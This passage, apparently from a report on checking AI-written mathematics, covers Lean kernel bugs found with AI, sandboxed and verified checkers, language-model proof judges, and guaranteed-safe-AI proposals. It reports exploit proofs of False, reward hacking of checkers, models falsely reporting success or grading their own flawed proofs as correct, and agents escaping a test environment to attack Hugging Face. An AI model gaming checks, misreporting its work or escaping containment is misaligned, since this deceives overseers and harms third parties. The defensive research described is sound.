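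People writing ordinary Lean code would not have encountered this bug, because Lean's frontend, which turns source text into input for the kernel, checks the same arguments. Only a *metaprogram*, code that constructs the kernel's input directly, could bypass that check. De Moura describes the fault as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", meaning that the rules of Lean's logic were fine but the program failed to apply one of them. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

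Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in Rust, and it did check the arguments that Lean's kernel missed. But the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a type name. The disproof's error was in a part that Lean's kernel didn't check, and the nanoda bug kept the old copy from detecting it. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and it was fixed in the latest version.

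Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

### Other bugs found with AI

The Collatz bug was one of several. Six days before Gopinathan's report, Lean's developers had fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes of July 22, 2026, such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. People also found seven bugs with Claude's help in Rocq, an older proof assistant called Coq until 2025.

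Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then examined Lean's kernel using an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found six more programming mistakes. Lean's release notes of August 10, 2026 classify three of them as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. Later that month Selsam reported three more ways to prove `False`, found with OpenAI's internal models.

**Inconsistent answers about equality.** The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its results and combined them, so if it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal, even though the test alone might have rejected that pair. Its answers therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made, and this inconsistency was enough to derive a contradiction. According to Lean's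 release notes of August 21, 2026, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits. The repaired kernel stores each comparison separately.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If someone could extract the number 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same proposition, 0 would have to equal 1, so the kernel restricts what data can be extracted from proofs. To apply this restriction, it first checks whether it is dealing with a proposition. The kernel wrongly classified some malformed expressions as non-propositions instead of rejecting them, so it didn't apply the restriction.

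Lean's *runtime*, the code that supports a running program, counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free objects no longer in use. The counter could overflow, and the runtime might then free an object that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could lead to a proof of `False` even though the kernel's own code was correct.

The trusted base also includes code from outside the Lean project. Lean uses GMP, a widely used library, for arithmetic on very large numbers, and older versions of GMP have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases. Some of Lean's Linux releases included one of those versions. The August 21 release switched to a newer version and limited the size of the numbers the kernel will compute with.

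In September the security company Trail of Bits (2026) published *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Its researchers had used GPT-5.6 to review code and found a fault in the function that extracts substrings. Lean's editor showed blue check marks beside their nonsensical proof. They stress that this was not a kernel bug, but a reader couldn't have known that from the check marks.

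### Why strong proposers make rare faults matter more

All three of Selsam's later exploits need "a deliberately constructed input rather than ordinary source code", according to Lean's release notes of September 14, 2026. A mathematician's honest mistake is very unlikely to take that form. The kernel's rate of false acceptance for honest proofs was therefore probably close to zero even before the repairs, and by the formula for accepted candidates, nearly all the honest proofs it accepted would have been right.

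But that rate depends on the proposer as well as the kernel. A proposer that has found one working exploit can get every false theorem accepted until someone fixes the bug. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, observe that a proposer affects only the order in which candidates reach a checker. A bad order just wastes time if the checker is sound. But if the checker has a rare fault, a strong model might reach a candidate that triggers it early, while a random search might never reach one.

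Exploits also offer the greatest advantage on the hardest problems. A real proof usually takes more work to find when the theorem is harder, but a proof of `False` works equally well for every theorem. Each GPT-6 Astra success on FrontierMath Erdős cost roughly $10,000. If finding a kernel bug cost less, a search that rewarded only acceptance by the checker would favour exploiting the bug, just as AlphaEvolve favoured programs that exploited its evaluators.

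*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an older Lean bug that let the `apply?` tactic report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. A prover rewarded for exploiting this bug during training would learn to do it more often. The paper therefore recommends using the strictest available checks during training as well as evaluation.

Kang and Kim also describe a much larger incident in which AI agents exploited the software around them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. Most of them cheated to complete their tasks, and about 700 escaped through previously unknown vulnerabilities and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that current models can find and combine bugs in software that people have tested. It doesn't show that a model asked for a proof would attack Lean, because OpenAI had asked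 these agents to find exploits and had switched off its production safeguards.

The same skill helps the people who repair checkers. Selsam's reports led to fixes and extra safeguards throughout the kernel. In a Xena post, Buzzard rejects the view that Lean verification means little because Lean had a soundness bug and may have more, which AI systems will exploit. Buzzard also rejects the opposite view, that a paper is definitely correct if it comes with Lean code.

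### Checking in a separate process

After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send the kernel such input. De Moura considers this misguided because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory, and neither route goes through the frontend. He would instead have the kernel check everything itself, in a process that the submitted code can't reach.

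Comparator keeps the trusted statement in a file called the *challenge*. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, then exports the proof term as data. According to Lean's reference manual, it does all the checking outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere. Even if malicious code tampered with the exported data, the altered proof would pass only if the kernel accepted it and its theorem matched the one in the challenge.

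This removes the submitted code, its tactics and the process that built it from the trusted base. Comparator also disallows `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a statement by running compiled code and trusting the answer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* explains that this tactic adds Lean's whole compiler to the trusted base, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`.

Comparator still assumes that the challenge is right, so a participant in the Zulip Chat Archive warned that generating it automatically from an untrusted source, such as an AI system, would be an easy mistake to make. Adding more kernels wouldn't catch an incorrect challenge, and six kernel checks accepted Karazoupis's misworded Goldbach conjecture.

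The kernel must still be trusted too. The August 10 release notes list five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Comparator was immune to three, but the other two would have made it accept invalid proofs if it used only the official kernel. The Collatz bug was one of those two, according to Lean's release notes of July 28, 2026.

### Several independent kernels

Comparator can also run a proof through nanoda, although Lean's *Comparator* documentation lists this as optional. Since the Collatz episode, the public website that runs Comparator has used nanoda by default. The two kernels have different authors and use different programming languages, so they are less likely to contain the same mistake. Comparing nanoda's behaviour on the bugs of July and August gives some idea of how much this helps:

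| Fault in Lean | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Missing check used in the Collatz disproof | Not present in nanoda, but a week-old version accepted the disproof because of its own bug |
| Six mistakes Selsam found first | Caught all six |
| Inconsistent answers about equality | Caught both exploits |
| Data taken from a proof | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing memory counter | Unaffected, because nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime |

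A second kernel would therefore have caught most, but not all, of these faults. The false proof that extracted data from a proof is a more serious problem for independent checking than the Collatz disproof, because the same trick worked on both kernels. The developers believe a third kernel, lean4lean, does not have that bug.

Lean4lean did have the Collatz bug, though. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the checker, which is written in Lean, as the first complete alternative to Lean 4's official kernel. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. But Carneiro had based its treatment of inductive types on the official code, so the two kernels weren't independent on this point, despite being written in different languages, and lean4lean inherited the missing check.

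Even truly independent kernels offer less protection against a deliberate attack than against accidents. If two kernels each accept one in a million randomly chosen wrong proofs, and their failures are unrelated, only about one in a trillion will pass both. But an attacker can look for one bug in each kernel and write a proof that exploits both, as the Collatz disproof did. Each extra kernel still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to find another bug and fit all the exploits into one proof. Users also have to keep every kernel up to date, since attackers can learn an old version's weaknesses from public bug reports.

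### Kernels with a proof of consistency

Another approach is to prove that a kernel has no bugs of this kind. Carneiro had already begun to verify lean4lean, but by August 2026 the proof of consistency did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says completing that part would have revealed the bug.

In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean 4.35.0 included con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

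The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory. Roughly speaking, a model interprets each type as a set and each expression of that type as a member of the set. `False` becomes the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to be a member of it. The empty set has no members, so con-leche can never accept such a proof. The theorem covers every possible input, including those an attacker designs, whereas testing covers only inputs someone has tried.

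The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency, so some outside assumption is unavoidable. Hales describes earlier work by Benjamin Werner that translated a type theory similar to Lean's into ordinary set theory with additional axioms asserting that *inaccessible cardinals* exist. These are infinite sizes too large for the ordinary axioms to prove that they exist. If the set theory behind the model turned out to be contradictory, the proof would give no assurance about con-leche, but the contradiction would be a much bigger problem for mathematics than a faulty proof checker.

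The official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof. This is somewhat circular, because con-leche is meant to guard against bugs in that kernel, and such a bug could in principle have let through a faulty proof. Exploits are also a concern because Claude wrote code until the kernel accepted it. But the proof is stored as data, so people can check it with other kernels, and an exploit would have to work on those too to go undetected.

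A correct algorithm can still run incorrectly if the compiler or runtime has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust kernel called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code with Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. If a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime makes con-leche accept a bad proof, con-ron will probably reject it, because Rust is unlikely to have the same bug. Both kernels rely on con-leche's consistency proof, so they aren't fully independent.

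The table lists what each defence removes from the trusted base and what its users must still trust. Every defence also depends on the statement being right.

| Defence | No longer trusted | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator with the official kernel | Submitted code, tactics, hidden axioms | Kernel, sandbox, compiler and runtime |
| Adding nanoda | Any one kernel, Lean's runtime | That no proof fools both kernels |
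| Con-leche | Absence of programming mistakes in the kernel | Set theory, the kernel that checked the consistency proof, Lean's compiler and runtime |
| Adding con-ron | Lean's compiler and runtime alone | Set theory, the consistency proof, and that Lean and Rust don't fail in the same way |

A new command, `lake check`, exports a whole project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. Its "paranoid" setting also runs nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, plus a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

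Con-leche is fast enough for routine use. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. But de Moura acknowledges that the current method of exporting everything and rechecking it does not scale to much larger projects, such as Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Another project, on the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, exceeds 50 million lines. Extra kernels are most useful for proofs of this length, which are also the hardest to check that way.

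### The argument over stored proofs

Lawrence Paulson (2026), the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design is partly to blame. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written two days after Gopinathan's report, he argues for an approach that goes back to LCF, a 1970s proof assistant for which Robin Milner designed the programming language ML.

In an LCF-style system, theorems are a protected data type, and ML ensures that only the kernel's functions can create them. One function might take the theorems "p" and "q" and return the theorem "p and q". Tactics can call these functions in any order. Once a theorem exists, the system can discard the steps that led to it, whereas Lean keeps a proof term that records the inferences.

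Paulson considers these stored proofs a useless burden. They take up a lot of memory, and the usual justification is that an independent program can recheck them. Yet Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda had just failed on the Collatz disproof.

He also argues that systems with stored proofs tend to have too much in their kernels. Isabelle constructs inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic axioms, using code outside the kernel. This is tedious, but a mistake in that code can't create a contradiction, because the kernel still checks each inference. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, so a mistake in handling them can let it accept a proof of a contradiction.

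De Moura argues for storing proofs because a checker can then examine them in a separate process from the program that produced them. Other people can also write their own checkers and run them on the same proof.

The Collatz episode supports Paulson's argument for a small kernel. If Lean had built nested inductive types out of simpler ones, a missing check outside the kernel would probably have caused a rejected proof rather than a false theorem. But LCF's protected theorems would not have prevented the bug, because the faulty code was inside Lean's kernel. An LCF kernel with the same faulty rule would have created the same false theorem.

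The episode is weaker evidence against independent checking. Nanoda failed because of a bug that its developer had already fixed, and the current version would have rejected the disproof. The later bugs also count against Paulson's objection, since nanoda caught all six of Selsam's first finds and both equality exploits. People and AI systems discovered these faults by looking for bugs, not because nanoda had rejected a published proof. But someone deciding whether to accept a stranger's proof needs the second checker to reject invalid ones, and in most of these cases it would have.

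Stored proofs also help when the proposer may be hostile. In an LCF system, tactics normally run in the same process as the kernel, so the kernel's protection depends on the programming language and its runtime. A memory bug like the one Selsam found could break that protection. With Lean, a program written in another language and running on another machine can check the stored proof. An LCF system could also run its kernel in isolation, but without a stored proof, rechecking means repeating the whole construction.

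Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and Paulson does not claim that LCF systems are free of bugs. For people whose main concern is soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have had fewer. Both sides value verified kernels, and Paulson's ultimate recommendation is Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. Lean's developers are trying to reduce the amount of code that Paulson objects to. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean, and Breitner is updating con-leche's consistency proof as the official kernel changes.

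## Informal proofs judged by language models

Lean's kernel can only check proofs written in Lean. Mathematicians write most of their work in ordinary prose, and so do language models unless asked for code. No program can check prose by fixed rules, so systems that produce prose proofs usually use a language model as the judge. Acceptance then depends on a model's judgment, and the judge is often the same model that wrote the proof.

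Early results from having language models judge their own answers were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models including GPT-4 to review and revise their answers without outside feedback, and accuracy generally fell. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 planning problems, graph-colouring problems and a number puzzle. It did much worse when it critiqued its own solutions and much better when a sound external checker assessed them. Most of the improvement came from trying again whenever the checker rejected a solution. Those models are long out of date, and developers have since trained models specifically to judge proofs.

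### DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a single model that writes, reviews and revises proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025). Each review lists any faults found and gives the proof a score: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

A review can also be wrong. Suppose a proof must show that *x* + 1/*x* is at least 2 for every positive *x*. It multiplies both sides by *x* to get *x*² + 1 ≥ 2*x*, which holds because (*x* − 1)² is never negative. A reviewer might object that multiplying by *x* could reverse the inequality, but it can't, because *x* is positive. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, a *meta-verifier*, to assess whether the faults a review identifies are real and justify its score.

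On the hardest problems, the system works like this:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times.
2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its reviews, preferring reviews that found a fault.
3. For each of the 512 pairs, the model writes a revised proof.
4. The revised proofs join the pool, and the process repeats from step 2 until a proof passes all 64 of its reviews or 16 rounds have passed.

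Human experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. On the problems it failed to solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

Shao and colleagues also tested a simpler loop on problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad. Scores improved substantially when the model could revise a proof up to seven times instead of submitting its first attempt. These scores are weaker evidence than the experts' marks because they came from DeepSeek's own verifier.

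The team noticed that when the model wrote a proof and assessed it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find flaws. So they also trained it to assess its own proofs honestly.

### Rethlas

Rethlas, a system from a group led by researchers at Peking University, uses separate agents to write and check proofs. The generator keeps a record of its earlier drafts and failed attempts. The verifier starts afresh each time and sees only the current draft and its references, so it can't be swayed by the reasoning that led to a mistake. Drafting and checking continue until the verifier finds no critical errors and no gaps. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4 in most of the experiments that Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*.

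Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, compares Rethlas with language models working alone. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes. On a conjecture about polynomials attached to matroids, which generalize linear independence, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did not finish, while Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol found a counterexample in just under five hours. Rethlas did not solve another matroid problem in three runs, but its verifier rejected every draft, so it did not report a false success.

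Liu helped build Rethlas and chose these examples. Rethlas also has a search engine for theorems and detailed instructions for attacking a problem, so the comparisons don't show how much the verifier contributes.

The verifier can miss gaps. The algebraic groups proof relied on a theorem from a copyrighted book. Rethlas requires the full statement of any theorem it cites, and to avoid copying from the book, the generator cited a survey whose version of the theorem lacked the part the proof needed. Ju and colleagues describe a more thorough check of another Rethlas proof, which settled a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. A second system, Archon, translated the proof into Lean and had to fill nontrivial gaps in the prose and its references. The theorem was correct, and Comparator accepted the Lean version.

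### Errors that judges share

A separate instance of the model that wrote a proof can judge it without access to the original reasoning, but both instances have the same training and may make the same mistakes. This limits how much repeated reviews can help. If a judge misses the error in a flawed proof 30% of the time, independently on each review, ten reviews will all miss it about six times in a million. But if 10% of flawed proofs depend on a false lemma that the judge always accepts, those proofs will pass any number of reviews.

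*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit when one model reviewed each proof many times and voted. More votes helped at first, but the share of wrong proofs it caught soon levelled off.

Using models from different companies should make shared errors less common. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly reported that it had solved a problem and that a known limit was too weak. Separate Gemini and GPT verifiers rejected the proof for good reasons. The third verifier, Claude, returned a technical error, which the software recorded as another rejection. Treating an error as a rejection can't cause a false acceptance, but here it made two judgements look like a unanimous vote of three.

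Different models can miss the same mistake. Liu describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra checked an early draft in 12 independent rounds without finding an error. Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, then found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a single case, reported by one of OSVerify's developers, but it suggests that how a model looks for errors can matter more than which model is used.

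### How often judges accept wrong proofs

OSVerify splits refereeing between a *proposer* and a *validator*. The proposer repeatedly divides the proof into smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. The validator then takes one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator confirms at least one serious error.

Nie and colleagues expected that confirming a specific error would be easier than judging a whole proof. They tested this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. On a standard measure of how well a judge separates good from bad, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 when judging whole proofs and 0.90 when confirming specific errors.

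The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs each method accepted when allowed to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. All methods used gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Vote of 16 reviews | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

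The two figures are 100% because a single review rejected more than 5% of the correct proofs, so the only way to stay within the 5% limit was to accept every proof. They don't mean that a single review finds no errors.

Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate a judge faced with proofs beyond its ability. The best current models would probably do better on these problems. The test sets are also small. The First Proof set has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allows one wrong rejection.

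Even so, the figures can be used to estimate how much reading would be left for people. Suppose 1% of candidate proofs are correct and the judge rejects 5% of the correct ones. At the First Proof error rates, an expert would have to read about 68 accepted proofs for every correct one after a vote of 16 reviews and about 45 after OSVerify, compared with 100 proofs if there were no judge.

The risk of a false acceptance also grows with the length of a proof. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, has several agents prove small facts and store them for one another. In one project it stored 3,157 facts, and the final theorem depended on 499 of them. If each of those 499 had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, there would be a 39% chance that at least one was. Danus relies only on a model's approval of each fact, whereas AlphaGeometry2's engine proves every shared fact. Liu lists occasional false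 acceptances among Danus's limitations.

### What thirty referees found

First Proof has held three rounds in 2026. In the first, some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. For the second, the organisers recruited thirty expert referees and ran the AI systems themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give the results in *First Proof Second Batch*.

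Four systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. They produced 39 solutions. Two or three referees read each one without knowing which system had written it, and the editors then rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the repair.

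Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution in the top two categories. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this count combines the successes of all four systems, so 70% isn't any single system's score. On two more problems, the best solution needed major revisions. On the remaining one, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, no system made substantial progress.

The referees repeatedly found that the solutions gave meticulous detail on routine steps but skipped over the hardest ones. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain it.

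Problem 3 produced both a good solution and a bad one. In the problem, non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability *p*. The problem is to find every *p* for which the included weights total at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are. For example, *p* = 0.4 fails because three weights of 1/3 reach a total of 0.4 only if at least two are included, which has a probability of 0.352.

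ProofCouncil, a system from a team led by researchers at ETH Zürich, ruled out every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* and for a new family, *p* = 2/*k* with *k* at least 6. All three referees recommended minor revisions. UCLA's system relied on a lemma that it presented as following from the literature. The referees constructed a counterexample to it, and all three recommended rejection.

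Experts don't always agree either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the referees' reports to test AI judges. It leaves out one system whose proofs had many errors and, of the roughly 30 remaining proofs, keeps only the 16 on which the referees agreed.

In the third round (October 2026), ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, according to First Proof (2026). Each problem was solved by at least one system. The one entry built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, made major errors on all ten. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against pooling the second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

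A rule change deducted points for wrong answers, so a system could do better by submitting nothing. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Siege, Anthropic's entry, left some problems unanswered. Withholding a doubtful proof matters much more here than in Lean, where a wrong proof wastes a little computing but none of a referee's time.

### Three withdrawn papers

OpenAI's October release also included many proofs written only in prose. The three papers the company withdrew contained a sign error, according to Buzzard's post on Xena. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

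A wrong sign is easy to overlook in a long calculation, but Lean's kernel would reject a step that depended on one. The three papers are less than 1% of the roughly 400 without Lean code. That figure includes only errors that someone found within a few weeks, so it isn't an estimate of how many of the papers are wrong.

Smaller mistakes seem to be much more common. Liu reports that OSVerify, running on GPT-6 Astra, reviewed 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed them all. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after corrections. All 11 papers made claims about central problems, so they may not be typical of the release.

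### What prose makes possible

A prose proof can use any published theorem, even one that is not in Mathlib. The second First Proof round included a problem about a heat equation with random noise and a force concentrated at a single value. One system solved it by a different method from the human authors', and the referees were impressed. The problem can also keep its original wording, which avoids the risk of mistranslating it into Lean.

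Human referees can reward partial progress too. The mathematicians who set problem 3 had themselves proved the inequality only for extremely small *p*, and ProofCouncil still got credit for its new cases. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that this kind of marking gives more nuanced verdicts than a formal check, but point out that it is subjective and that people have to repeat it for every new system.

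Attempts in prose can be very cheap. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in the third round cost $36, or $3.60 per problem, while FrontierMath Erdős allowed up to $300 for each attempt at a Lean proof. The Erdős problems were unsolved and probably much harder, so this isn't a direct comparison. The $36 also excludes the referees' time. ProofCouncil succeeded on two more problems, but its run cost $1,888.

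A prose proof can explain why a theorem is true, though AI systems often do this badly. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition, and referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

Experts who can follow an argument may be able to improve it, as happened with Rethlas's counterexample about matroid polynomials. According to Liu, the prompt covered only the conjecture that all the roots of these polynomials are real, and Rethlas did no more than disprove it. Rethlas did not identify its construction as relevant to a second conjecture, that the coefficients are *log-concave*, meaning that the square of each one is at least the product of its two neighbours.

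Mathematicians then turned the construction into a general method and gave it a geometric interpretation. They used it to prove that the coefficients can fall and later rise again, which refutes both conjectures. For example, a sequence containing 5, 3 and 4 in a row can't be log-concave, because 3² is less than 5 × 4. Their work required understanding the argument, so it was also a much closer check than another model's approval.

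## Verified software and guaranteed safe AI: formal checking outside mathematics

Programs, unlike prose proofs, are already in a formal language. Someone can therefore write a *specification* in Lean, a statement of what a program should do, and have the kernel check a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. Computer scientists call this *formal verification*.

### Specifying a sorting program

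Suppose a program should put a list of numbers in increasing order, and its specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Repeats have to count too, or a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. In Lean, the corrected statement might look like this:

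```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

The first half requires each number to be no larger than any number after it, and the second requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input.

A program can meet both requirements and still be useless, because the theorem sets no limit on running time. For example, a program could try every ordering until it finds a sorted one, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orderings. Such a gap in the specification is the software equivalent of a misformalized theorem. A proposer rewarded for any accepted program can exploit it, much as AlphaEvolve exploited faulty scoring programs.

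### Two bugs outside the proofs

In 2026 ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem alone would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged, but lean-zip's other proofs cover the compression method.

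The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt in April to break the library. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. The agent relied mainly on *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many altered inputs to see whether any make it fail. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

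One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made it crash. Nobody had written a specification for this part, so there was no proof about it.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, but sums on a 64-bit computer start again from zero at 2<sup>64</sup>. If *n* was 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then read far more than that into them, overwriting the memory after them. A fix listed in Lean's release notes of April 14, 2026 turns such overflows into an ordinary out-of-memory error.

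In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, De Moura told Lorica (2026) that trusting a result proved in Lean requires trusting only the kernel. But running a verified program also means relying on the compiler, the runtime and the hardware. The blog post compares the lean-zip bugs with 2011 tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Those tests found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation code.

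### Proofs for existing software

According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, with an average of about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly. But they cover only security properties, so a library with such a proof could still return wrong answers.

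A specification is easier to trust when the system proposing the proof didn't write it. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a system for verifying cryptographic code that is already in use. Tools translate the code from Rust into Lean, and separate libraries supply the mathematical definitions it has to match. AI provers then try to prove that it matches them. The provers can't make their task easier by weakening the definitions, but a mistake in the translation from Rust could still make a proof apply to the wrong program.

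### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use a similar arrangement for AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a verifier approve an AI system's outputs before they take effect. The verifier uses a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, and a *world model*, which describes mathematically what effects an output would have. It tries to prove that the system or its output meets the specification according to the model, or at least to put an upper limit on the probability of failure.

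A self-driving car needs a world model because its specification is about what happens on the road, whereas a sorting program's specification concerns only its input and output. For the car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a ranked set of driving rules as the specification and a world model that includes other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. A smaller set of core rules would apply when conditions fall outside the model.

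The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI system works or whether anyone understands it. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using a proof-writing AI that is trained only on mathematics and computer science and interacts only with a theorem prover. It would know little about the rest of the world, which they expect to limit its ability to seek power. Developers have mostly used general language models instead, as Anthropic did with Claude.

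Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made an earlier version of the proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, engineers would start with simple parts, such as sensors and memory, and prove that each meets its specification. They would then combine these parts into larger systems and prove that those meet their specifications too. The hardware also needs proofs because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses. Possible products include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them.

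Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace some neural networks with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as Python code, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those used in training.

### What funders have supported

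ARIA, a British government research agency, is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that AI could safely run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does.

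The plan has changed a lot since then. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, so the agency cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised ones and moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids and air traffic control.

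Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since replaced Dalrymple as director. She writes in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (Ammann, 2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

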